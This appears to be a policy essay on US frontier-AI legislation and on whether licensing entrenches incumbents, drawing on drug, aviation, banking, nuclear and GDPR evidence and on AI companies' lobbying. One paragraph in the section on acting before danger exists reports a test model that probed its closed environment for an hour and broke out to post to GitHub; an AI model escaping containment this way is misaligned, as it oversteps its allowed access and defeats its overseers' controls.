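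The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three tiers of duties. Every company that had trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to publish a report on each new model by the time it is released. A company that, over three years, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development would also need a published safety plan and an annual audit. The plan would have to meet federal minimum requirements, which critics of the state laws had asked for. Companies in the top tier, which starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to hire an independent verifier who could see their unredacted records at any time. The Commerce Department would license the verifiers but not the developers.

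This is close to the company-based regulation that Ball and Ramakrishnan recommended. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, quotes a supporter who says that tying the rules to research spending would spare smaller innovators from red tape. The rules would still cover Dunmore, though. In the second section, it earned $200 million and spent $700 million on research, which kept it out of Anthropic's plan. After three such years, it would be in the FRONTIER Act's middle tier. Officials could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

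Dunmore could release its model without anyone's permission. To stop it, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find an imminent risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The risk would also have to come from the model helping with certain weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and each renewal would require a new finding. If Dunmore asked for a hearing, the Secretary would have to justify the order. Defying the order could cost Dunmore up to $10 million a day.

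These orders could apply to a model before its release, so the bill could prevent harm as well as respond to it. But the requirement of an imminent risk is demanding. If a verifier concluded that a model's catastrophic risk outweighed its benefits, but that no disaster was close, the Secretary could not use the emergency power and the developer could go ahead. In November 2026 Trahan proposed a revision that would add corrective orders.

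Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act, just after OpenAI disclosed a serious cyber incident involving two of its models. The bill would require companies to build in the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The Department of Homeland Security would consult the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence before using its power under the bill, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), an article posted by Lieu's office. The duty to build the switch may be the more useful part of the bill, since an order to shut down a model achieves nothing if the company can't carry it out.

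In November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. The bill would combine safety plans, incident reports and outside checks with civil penalties and emergency powers, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). It would let states adopt stronger protections, whereas the FRONTIER Act would bar them from adding their own rules on frontier transparency, audits and incident reports. The sponsors were still asking experts for advice on the text.

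Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was.

### Acting before the danger exists

The main criticism of oversight without a license is that it acts too late. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) argues that outside researchers typically get involved only after something has gone wrong, while companies make the important decisions alone. It proposes putting independent examiners inside the companies, much as the Pentagon stations inspectors in weapons factories. Federal agencies would also sort models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each, as they do for nuclear facilities and dangerous germs.

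Supporters of this kind of oversight can reply that a license for releasing a model may also come too late. In 2026 OpenAI was testing a model in an environment closed off from the wider internet. The model had conflicting instructions about where to post a result, one of which was to use GitHub. It spent an hour finding weaknesses in the environment and then broke out to post the result on GitHub, Kahn reports. A rule about release would not have applied, because OpenAI had not released the model. An examiner working in the building might have noticed. A license to train the model would have given officials an earlier chance to act, but they would have had to predict the problem before the model existed.

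The reply is weaker for hazards that the law doesn't name. The danger from the third section's example, a model that could crash the stock market, would not fit any of the FRONTIER Act's three kinds of catastrophic risk, so an examiner who noticed it could warn the company but could not get an emergency order. Congress could broaden the definition of catastrophic risk without creating a license, though officials would then have more room to abuse the emergency power.

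Timing is the harder problem for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them once they are released. Dunmore could publish its report on a new model at the moment of release, which would be too late for officials to act on it. Congress could require developers to give 30 days' notice before publishing a frontier model's weights, and let officials object during that time. If officials did not object, the developer could publish the weights when the notice period ended.

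## What licensing did to competition in drugs, aviation, banking and nuclear power

If licenses protect incumbents, then in industries that already require them, new companies should become rarer after a licensing law gets stricter, and large companies should get permission more easily than small ones. Economists have tested both predictions most thoroughly on drugs, because a drug company needs approval for each new product and researchers can measure how long the approval took. There is less evidence on aviation, banking and nuclear power, and it is mixed.

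### New drugs after 1962

In 1962 Congress largely ended the rule that let a company sell any new drug the FDA had not rejected within 60 days. It also required companies to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over tests on people. Companies introduced fewer new chemical entities (drugs whose active compound nobody had sold before) afterward. The average fell from 42 a year between 1951 and 1962 to 16 a year between 1963 and 1970.

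Sam Peltzman blamed the law for the whole decline in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). He estimated how the supply of new drugs had followed demand between 1948 and 1962, and used that relationship to predict how many would have appeared without the law. He took the difference between the prediction and the actual number as the law's effect. As the Becker Friedman Institute explains, he then compared what consumers gained by not buying ineffective drugs with what they lost because effective ones never reached the market. He estimated that the losses were much larger.

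Peltzman's method attributes the effects of any other changes after 1962 to the law. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*, list several other possible causes of the decline in new drugs. Chemists might have used up the easy discoveries in the 1950s. The thalidomide disaster could have made doctors and companies more cautious without any new law, and better safety science made testing more expensive. The FDA's initial argument that only unimportant drugs had disappeared is doubtful. New drugs' share of all drug sales fell from 20% to 5.5% over the decade, and Peltzman's data suggest that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective even before the law.

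Grabowski and colleagues compared the United States with Britain to separate the effect of regulation from other causes of the decline in new drugs per dollar of research. A shortage of discoveries or fear of another thalidomide should have affected British companies too, but Britain did not require proof that a drug worked until 1971. Research productivity fell in both countries, but more steeply in the United States. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, report that regulation by itself roughly doubled the cost of each new American drug. The true effect may have been larger, because Britain began its own safety reviews in 1963 and its companies also developed drugs for the American market, both of which would have made British research less productive.

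The law also seems to have changed who produced new drugs. In this table, from Grabowski and Vernon's figures, "innovation" means the sales of new drugs in their first three years.

| | 1957–61 | 1962–66 | 1967–71 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entities | 233 | 93 | 76 |
| Companies that introduced at least one | 51 | 34 | 23 |
| Four largest companies' share of innovation | 24.0% | 25.0% | 48.7% |
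| Four largest companies' share of all drug sales | 26.5% | 24.0% | 26.1% |

Sales of the four largest companies' new drugs rose from about $293 million in the first period to $354 million in the last, while sales of other companies' new drugs fell from $927 million to $373 million. This is close to what critics of an AI license fear. But the largest companies' share of all drug sales had hardly changed by 1971.

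Large companies with foreign laboratories and customers could also learn about a drug and earn money from it while the FDA was still deciding. Fifteen large American companies did nearly all of their first human tests in the United States before 1966, but by 1974 they were testing about half of their new compounds abroad first. A small company without these foreign operations could license its drug to a foreign partner, but on worse terms.

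Easier approval can restore competition. In *Peltzman Revisited*, Mulligan (2021) finds that more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell after Congress changed the rules for generic drugs in 2017. He estimates that easier approval of generics discourages the invention of new drugs, but that the benefit to consumers outweighs this loss.

It is hard to say how much the 1962 law improved safety. The FDA had already kept thalidomide off the market under the 1938 law, because its reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for more data until reports of birth defects arrived from Europe. *Certified Safe* puts the number of abnormal births caused by thalidomide at 17 in the United States, compared with thousands abroad. The Cato Institute (2024) quotes two drug researchers who believe that even the 1962 rules would not have stopped the drug. The episode is better evidence for waiting than for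 testing, because Americans benefited from the delay only after other countries had released the drug first. An AI agency could not count on that kind of warning if developers released their models everywhere on the same day.

### Why larger drug companies get faster approval

Among companies that did reach the FDA, larger ones also won approval faster. *Why Do Bigger Firms Receive Faster Drug Approvals?* (Carpenter, Feinstein and colleagues, 2004) covers 766 drugs submitted between 1979 and 2000. Including drugs that the FDA had not approved, which most earlier researchers had left out, more than doubled the estimated advantage of large companies. After 15 months the FDA had approved over 40% of applications from companies with more than $13.4 billion in sales, but only 15% of those from small companies.

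Political influence doesn't explain the differences in approval times well. Foreign companies got approval about two months faster than American ones, and older companies waited about three months longer for every additional 51 years of age, even though influence should have favored old American companies with long-standing connections. Lobbying seemed to help in some tests, but the effect mostly disappeared after controlling for how many drugs a company had submitted before. Six more previous applications shortened the wait by about three months.

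Carpenter and colleagues attribute as much as 70% of large companies' advantage to the FDA's familiarity with them and their tendency to be early with a drug for a given disease. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees for reviewing their drugs. In the study, previous applications and mergers account for over 60% of the effect of company size before that change but less than 10% afterward, so something else must have helped large companies in the 1990s. The study also covers only drugs that were submitted, and some companies may have given up on a drug earlier because they expected a long wait. The Mercatus Center reports that kinds of disease with review times three months longer have, on average, one fewer drug in development.

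Other researchers disagree about the 1990s. Mary Olson, a political economist, found that the FDA paid less attention to companies' characteristics once it had the fees, which made approval more equal. A 2026 review by Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, covered 15 studies and found mixed results. Carpenter or Olson led eight of the 15 studies. Ten of the 15 mainly measured how quickly the FDA made decisions, not whether those decisions were right.

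Carpenter (2004), in *Protection without Capture*, shows mathematically how an agency can favor incumbents even if no company has any influence over it. The agency learns about a product's danger from test results that arrive over time. Approving a bad product would damage its reputation, and a recall would not repair the damage. So it is not enough for the product to look just safe enough. The agency waits for a margin, which shrinks as it becomes more certain. Its uncertainty after *t* months of review is

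*S* = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (*s* + *v*) + *t* ÷ *n*)

Here *s* is how much products in general vary in danger, *v* is how unsure the agency is about this particular company, and *n* is how noisy the tests are. The agency learns about a company from every product the company submits, which reduces *v*.

Suppose that Calloway and Pellow, the hypothetical large and small AI developers from an earlier section, submit equally safe models. Let *s* be 1 and *n* be 12. The agency knows Calloway well, so Calloway's *v* is 0, but Pellow is new, so its *v* is 1. For simplicity, suppose the agency approves each model as soon as *S* falls to 0.5. Calloway waits 12 months and Pellow waits 18, even though the agency applied the same rule to both and did not favor Calloway.

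Calloway could keep this advantage even if its safety record were slightly worse than average, because a known risk needs a smaller margin than an unknown one. The advantage shrinks during a long review, as evidence about the product gradually comes to matter more than the company's history.

Pressure from customers can also protect early entrants. In the 1980s, AIDS patients pressed the FDA strongly for a treatment. The pressure eased after the agency approved AZT in 1987, and until at least 1992 later AIDS drugs took longer to approve, though some were arguably better. An AI agency might likewise hurry to approve the first model that could do a valuable job, then face fewer complaints about delaying the second. Zucker (2010), in *Early Entrant Protection in Approval Regulation*, points out that regulatory capture could produce the same pattern.

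Carpenter says Stigler was wrong to infer a regulation's purpose from who benefits. If large companies' advantage disappeared when researchers compared them with small companies that had equally long histories at the agency, that would count against regulatory capture.

Large companies might also benefit from the agency's mistakes. Carpenter and Ting conclude in *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* that when testing before an application is short, wrongly approved products are more likely to come from large companies, which can test more cheaply, while wrongly rejected products come mainly from small ones. The pattern reverses when testing is long. AI models take much less time to test than drugs, so the finding for short testing seems more relevant to them.

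The FDA has sometimes been too lenient. In 2021 it approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab against the advice of its own expert committee, and a congressional inquiry found that officials had worked inappropriately with the manufacturer. In 2016 the head of its drug center overruled her scientists to approve a drug for muscular dystrophy, partly because a rejection might have ruined the manufacturer, Sarepta. Sarepta was small, so leniency doesn't always help large companies. In *Prescription for Error?* (Harvard Magazine, 2008), Carpenter blamed the flaws in drug review more on laws that tried to balance safety against speed than on greedy manufacturers or inept officials.

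In drugs, then, there is good evidence of a barrier to small companies but only scattered evidence that the industry captured the regulator.

### Airlines and aircraft

American aviation has had two kinds of license, one controlling entry to the market and one certifying safety. From 1938 to 1978 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. An applicant had to show that the public needed its service, and existing airlines could object. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications to start a scheduled airline and granted none. After Congress began dismantling this system in 1978, new airlines entered and average inflation-adjusted fares fell. The rate of fatal accidents kept declining, because airlines still needed a safety certificate from the FAA.

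This license protected incumbents more completely than any other discussed here, and it had nothing to do with safety. An AI agency that could consider only whether a model was safe would have less power to protect OpenAI than one that could consider whether the country needed another developer.

The FAA's certification of aircraft designs had the opposite problem. The law lets the FAA delegate much of the work to the manufacturer's own employees. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, overseen by an FAA office with a few dozen staff. The Boeing employees helped certify the 737 MAX, which had new software that could push the plane's nose down when a single sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The sensor readings were wrong on two flights, in Indonesia in 2018 and Ethiopia in 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

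A panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions reported in 2019 that the FAA had not understood the software well enough to judge it. In September 2020, the House transportation committee reported that Boeing had withheld important information from the FAA, that Boeing employees had sometimes failed to pass on what they knew, and that FAA managers had overruled their own experts after Boeing objected. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents who did certification work said they had felt undue pressure.

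This was corrosive capture, the kind that weakens rules, or something close to it. Competition contributed to it, because Boeing was hurrying to match a new Airbus model and wanted to spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. The FAA's reliance on Boeing's staff made it possible for the company to cut corners. Boeing and Airbus make nearly all of the world's large airliners, but developing one costs billions of dollars, so nobody can say how many more manufacturers there would be without certification.

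Flying is still very safe. *Certified Safe* counted two deaths in American commercial aviation between 2010 and 2024, with more than ten million flights a year. That count excludes the MAX crashes because they happened abroad, although the FAA had approved the plane. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided over Washington, killing 67 people. Certification deserves some credit for the safe years, as do better engines, pilot training and careful accident investigation.

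### New banks after the financial crisis

To open a bank in the United States, investors need a charter from a state or from a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency. In practice they also need deposit insurance from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). They have to show enough capital, competent managers and a believable business plan. Investors opened more than 2,000 banks between 1990 and 2008, or over 100 a year, but only seven in total from 2009 to 2013.

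Regulation had become stricter. In 2009 the FDIC extended its special supervision of new banks from three years to seven, and Congress added many other rules in 2010. But interest rates had also fallen close to zero. A new bank earns most of its income from the difference between the interest it charges borrowers and the interest it pays depositors, and low rates shrink that difference.

Robert Adams and Jacob Gramlich, economists at the Federal Reserve, tried to separate these causes in *Where Are All the New Banks?* (2016). Using data from 1976 onward, they estimated how bank openings in local markets had responded to economic conditions. They then calculated that at least 75% of the decline after the crisis would have occurred even if regulation had stayed the same.

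If the decline was about 100 banks a year, the remaining 25% means that regulation could have prevented up to 25 openings a year, at a time when fewer than two banks a year were opening. Later events also raise doubts about the role of interest rates. The FDIC returned to three years of special supervision in 2016, and interest rates rose above 5% in 2023, yet the number of new banks stayed far below 100 a year through 2024. Perhaps small banks had become less profitable for other reasons, such as the cost of technology, or perhaps the rules of 2010 were a heavier burden than the Fed economists' estimate suggests.

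The FDIC had a good reason to be strict about new banks, unrelated to protecting big ones. Of the 1,042 banks that opened between 2000 and 2008, 133 (12.8%) had failed by 2015, compared with 4.9% of small established banks. Its strictness probably prevented some failures, but it also kept out banks that would have survived.

Supervision of banks that are already open shows the corrosive problem more clearly. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied state-chartered banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. Both apply the same rules to the same banks, but the federal examiners lowered banks' ratings nearly twice as often. The states' leniency was associated with more bank failures. The study found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. They seemed to worry more about the local economy,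 and some states had fewer resources. An AI agency could become lenient in the same way if its officials worried about falling behind China or hurting the stock market, even if no one lobbied them.

### Nuclear power

A company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) both to build a reactor and to run it, and since 1989 it has been able to apply for both at once. The company behind the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied in 2008 and got its license in 2012. Construction then took 11 years for the first reactor and 12 for the second, and the total cost rose from about $14 billion to about $35 billion. Licensing took far less time than construction in this case, although NRC rules also affect how companies build.

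Approval is a bigger obstacle for a newcomer with a new design. NuScale, which designs small reactors, said it spent more than $500 million and two million hours of work preparing its application. The NRC began a full review in 2017 and certified the design in 2023. A small startup would need very patient investors to pay for that process.

People who blame regulation for the nuclear industry's decline point out that the cost of American reactors soared in the 1970s as safety requirements multiplied, sometimes during construction. Skeptics answer that demand for electricity grew more slowly after 1973, interest rates rose, and utilities managed their projects badly. The stricter rules that followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania cannot have started the decline, because American utilities had placed their last reactor orders of that era in 1978.

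Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020) found in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* that more than half of the increase in the cost of American plants between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the building that surrounds the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety regulation. Soft costs are hard to separate from the cost of regulation, though, because a rule that requires more inspections and paperwork also requires more supervisors.

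*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States but fell in South Korea, which also licenses its reactors. Critics objected that the figures left out interest during construction, the cost that delays increase most. Even so, South Korea's experience makes it hard to argue that licensing by itself ruins an industry. South Korea repeatedly built similar reactors, while American utilities kept ordering different ones.

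The barrier to entry did not make the incumbents rich. Westinghouse, the leading American reactor company, went bankrupt in 2017. If anyone gained, it was the owners of coal and gas plants. But the NRC has been lenient toward existing plants. In 2001 its staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year, but let it run until February 2002. Workers then found that acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost all the way through the reactor's lid. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the staff had allowed the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses.

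No accident at an American commercial reactor is known to have killed a member of the public through radiation, and strict licensing probably helped. But coal plants ran in place of some of the reactors that utilities canceled, and coal smoke kills people every year, so licensing could have made the public less safe overall.

### The European data protection law

Companies that handle personal data must comply with the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, but they don't need a license to start. The regulation is therefore a test of only one of the three ways critics say licensing would entrench incumbents, the cost of compliance.

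Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked which outside companies more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and traffic measurement. A week after the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect, websites were using 15% fewer of these companies for European visitors. They were more likely to keep the biggest ones, so market concentration rose by 17%, and Google and Facebook gained share. Both changes had disappeared overall by the end of 2018, but they lasted in advertising, which regulators were watching most closely.

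The privacy gain faded along with the harm to competition, at least by this measure. This suggests that both arose because website owners dropped small suppliers as a precaution, and that both faded as the owners became less afraid of fines. The researchers explained the shift without relying on regulatory capture. Website owners worried about breaking the law tend to choose suppliers with large legal departments, and a bank buying an AI model might do the same.

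The damage to apps lasted longer. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) examined 4.1 million apps in Google's store between 2016 and 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that disappeared had few users, but some of those that were never released would probably have been popular. Most of these app makers were tiny compared with a frontier developer, so the study is better evidence of what would happen without a threshold than of what a license for the largest models would do.

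### Where AI differs

Frontier AI has far fewer companies than any of these industries had when its rules became strict. The number of companies introducing new drugs fell from 51 to 23, which still left patients with many sources of new drugs. If a license drove out one of three leading AI developers, only two would remain. Checking an AI agency for bias would also be difficult, because Carpenter and colleagues needed hundreds of applications to explain the large drug companies' advantage, and an AI agency might see only a dozen or so frontier models a year.

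Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval may work best in an industry with few companies, because officials can keep track of them all. This is awkward for supporters of a license, since the concentration that critics fear would also make the license easier to enforce.

Pellow's extra six months of waiting would also do more harm in AI than in drugs, because models go out of date faster. If a drug sells for ten years before cheap copies appear, its maker loses about 5% of that time to a six-month delay. The developer of an AI model that stays competitive for one year would lose half.

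AI lacks settled tests, which would widen the gap in waiting times. In Carpenter's equation, worse tests mean a higher *n*. If *n* doubles from 12 to 24, Calloway waits 24 months and Pellow waits 36, so the gap between them doubles to a year. Officials who can't learn much from the tests rely on what they know about the company, so better tests would help newcomers most.

The gap might be smaller than this if a developer's record were a poor guide to its next model. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, so every patient who takes it adds to what the FDA knows. AI developers and their customers keep modifying models, and Carpenter and Ezell warn that evidence about one version may not apply to another. If Calloway's sixth model worked quite differently from its first five, examiners would have less reason to trust it quickly.

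AI also differs in who gets hurt. The main victims of a bad drug are the patients who take it, and most of the people who die in a plane crash are passengers. Customers avoid a company that has harmed people like them, which gives it a reason to be careful even when its regulator is lax. If a criminal used a model to start an epidemic, most of the victims would never have used the model, so the developer's customers might see no reason to leave.

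Nuclear power is the closest match to AI in this respect, because a serious accident would harm people with no connection to the plant's owner. But the neighbors of a proposed reactor know they are at risk, and they have often organized, hired lawyers and asked the NRC for a hearing. Nobody knows in advance who would die in an AI-enabled epidemic, so the people at risk have no such group to represent them. The businesses that want a new model released quickly would be much easier to organize. By Stigler's own logic, an AI agency would then face more pressure to approve models too easily than to keep newcomers out.

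## What AI companies have lobbied for

Critics of a license say the leading AI companies want one because it would protect them from competition. If this protection theory is right, the companies should push for a license when legislators are actually writing a law, prefer terms that burden newcomers, and push harder as rivals catch up.

Sincere fear would explain Altman's 2023 request just as well. Executives who are afraid of what their next model could do should accept rules that cost their own companies money, and should want stricter rules as models improve. A more cynical explanation is that the request was lip service, and that companies praise regulation in general but find fault with each binding rule that comes close to passing. In 2023, Paul Barrett of New York University told Axios he worried that companies might call every bill not quite right, as they had done with bills on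 social media.

Companies' actions on real bills are better evidence of which theory is right than their speeches. Speeches can't settle the question because a company risks nothing by asking for a law that nobody has written.

### Europe and Washington, 2022–2023

OpenAI lobbied on the European Union's AI Act well before Altman proposed licensing to the Senate. Drafts of the Act put heavy duties on "high risk" AI systems, and OpenAI wanted its general-purpose models kept out of that category. It sent European officials a seven-page white paper in September 2022. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) published the white paper after Time magazine obtained records of the lobbying through freedom of information requests.

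OpenAI argued in the paper that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. The company opposed an amendment covering systems whose output people could mistake for human work, and asked for exceptions for tasks such as drafting exam questions. It also wanted to be able to update a model for safety reasons without waiting for a lengthy official assessment. A license that covered updates would impose the same kind of wait.

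OpenAI got much of what it wanted. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and included an exemption close to the one OpenAI had sought. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied for lighter duties on general-purpose models, so the result can't be attributed to OpenAI alone. OpenAI told Time that it had commented at policymakers' request and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

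Google and Microsoft argued that the strictest duties should fall on companies that apply AI to risky tasks, which are often smaller than the companies that build the models. This would have moved costs onto small companies, as the protection theory predicts. But most of those companies were customers, so Google would have gained little by driving them out of business.

The large companies also disagreed about federal licensing. Microsoft supported Altman's request, while Google and IBM preferred to rely on existing agencies. IBM told the White House that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle." Meta had not taken a position when Axios surveyed the companies in 2023. Google's reluctance is some evidence against the theory that large companies want licensing to protect themselves from competition, though Google was then trying to catch up with OpenAI and may have worried that a license would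 slow it down.

### California's SB 1047

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down, and certify before release that they had taken reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. They would not have needed anyone's approval, so the bill would not have created a license.

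OpenAI opposed the bill, which was about to pass, and argued that Congress should set the rules instead, though no federal bill to do so existed. This position was consistent with Altman's earlier request for a federal agency. Meta also objected, and critics warned that the risk of lawsuits would discourage companies from publishing their models' weights.

Microsoft and Anthropic asked for substantial changes to California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Anthropic wanted legislators to remove a proposed regulatory office and the state's power to sue over poor safety practices before any harm occurred. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, largely agreed to both changes in August 2024. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," though he was not certain. Elon Musk supported the bill, and at least 113 current and former employees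 of leading AI companies signed a letter urging Governor Gavin Newsom to approve it. Newsom vetoed it in September, partly because it singled out models by size and ignored how people used them.

OpenAI's opposition is evidence against sincere fear, at least as the company's main motive. It is weaker evidence against the protection theory than it seems, because the bill exempted nearly all startups. The bill would have raised the leaders' costs without doing much to keep out rivals, so a company looking for protection had little reason to support it. Critics who said the bill would entrench the leaders have more trouble explaining why OpenAI fought it. Musk's company, xAI, was a little over a year old and had far more to fear from a barrier than OpenAI did.

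### Altman's reversal and the fight over state laws

On May 16, 2023, OpenAI CEO Sam Altman asked senators for an agency that could grant and revoke licenses. On May 8, 2025, he testified before the Senate Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much it would hurt the United States in the AI race to adopt a heavy-handed system of prior approval like Europe's. Altman said it would be "disastrous." Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed system, so Altman had some room to support a narrower license, but he did not ask for one.

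All of Sam Altman's reasons for wanting a license in 2023 still applied in 2025. He had said it was meant for models far more powerful than GPT-4, and such models were now arriving, so any sincere fear of them should have grown. OpenAI also had more serious rivals, including xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, which should have made a barrier to entry more attractive. But the political situation had changed. Senator Ted Cruz and the new Trump administration opposed strict AI rules, and asking for a license would have annoyed both.

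The companies also tried to escape state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers cooperate voluntarily with the federal government and get relief from state AI rules in return. Congress then considered a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate to pass it. Amodei opposed the ban in the New York Times, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Anthropic later supported disclosure laws in California, New York and Illinois, which Amodei says it helped pass.

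These laws placed little burden on Anthropic, since it already published much of what they required. But it backed binding rules while its competitors were trying to prevent them, which would be surprising if the lip-service theory were true.

### Campaign money

The companies and their investors also spent heavily on campaigns for the November 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, a political group that wants light national rules in place of state ones, said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were Marc Andreessen's investment firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave his own money. The group's first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's frontier AI law who was running for Congress. By February 2026 Meta had set aside about $65 million for state elections, according to the New York Times. That month Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First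 Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

Most of this money went to people who wanted fewer rules. If the leading companies believed that strict regulation would protect them, Brockman and Meta were spending against their own interests. Anthropic's gift is consistent with both a desire for that protection and a sincere fear of AI's risks. In June 2026, Amodei also promised "substantial financial backing" for the company's legislative proposals.

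### Agreement on regulation in 2026

In the summer of 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published plans for outside testing of frontier models, all within about five weeks, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports. OpenAI's Sam Altman also proposed an American-led international forum that would certify companies and countries and use access to frontier models to make them comply.

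Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called Hassabis's plan "excellent." Altman, Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella had also praised it. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had not joined them, although Axios had heard that he was writing his own memo.

Most of this agreement was on something weaker than a license. The first stage of Hassabis's plan was voluntary, and OpenAI's blueprint would not have given officials the power to block a release. The companies also had a new reason to want a law. The federal government had intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay access to frontier models, and a company that expects officials to intervene anyway may prefer written rules to improvised ones.

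### The accusations against Anthropic

David Sacks made the best-known accusation in October 2025, when he was President Trump's adviser on AI. He wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," and blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied a week later that startups were among the company's most important customers and that California's disclosure law exempted smaller companies from its main duties.

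Sacks was more specific on the All-In Podcast in July 2026. He argued that labeling Chinese open-weight models as products of intellectual property theft, as some critics wanted, would scare off American startups that build on them. He named Cursor and Thinking Machines as companies that had built on them. *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic "doesn't want to have the competition." The motive is plausible because free models threaten a company that charges for access. But a stigma on Chinese models would be a different barrier from a license, and would need different evidence.

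In September 2026, Sacks accused the leading AI companies of wanting a cartel. Amodei had proposed in "We Must Pace the Frontier" that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that governments and industry together control the pace of development, and that the United States seek an agreement with China. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed within hours. By the next day, Sacks had replied on X that the companies were free to slow down but should stop pretending antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel." *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) adds that Sacks wanted product liability to discipline the companies and objected to an approval process that would replace it.

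Sacks had a reason to link a slowdown to an approval process. If the leading companies agreed to slow down, an outsider could overtake them, and a licensing requirement might prevent that. Amodei had written that it would help, for antitrust reasons, if the government mediated the companies' discussions. Seeking government involvement makes a secret cartel less likely, but companies might also seek it to make a cartel legal.

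Four consumers soon sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, SpaceXAI, under the Sherman Act, the main federal law against agreements that restrain competition. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports their claim that a coordinated slowdown could harm paying subscribers. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. It quotes Amodei saying that coordination would need an antitrust waiver, and Altman saying that OpenAI would not wait for one. Praise for a rival's essay is weak evidence of an agreement to slow down, but Altman's remark is harder to dismiss.

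Erick Erickson expanded on Sacks's case in his column *Against AI Regulatory Capture*, most of which he says Anthropic's model Claude wrote at his request. The column points out that Anthropic investors such as Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz also fund groups that campaign for AI regulation. This doesn't show whether the investment or the concern came first. Tallinn was funding work on AI risk years before Anthropic existed, so he may have invested because he was worried. The column also says that under an approval process based on model size, Anthropic would clear the threshold and startups would not, but a startup below the threshold would not need approval.

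A better criticism is that Amodei could believe everything he wrote and still be the wrong person to set the pace of AI development. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. If every company slowed down together, Anthropic would keep its lead.

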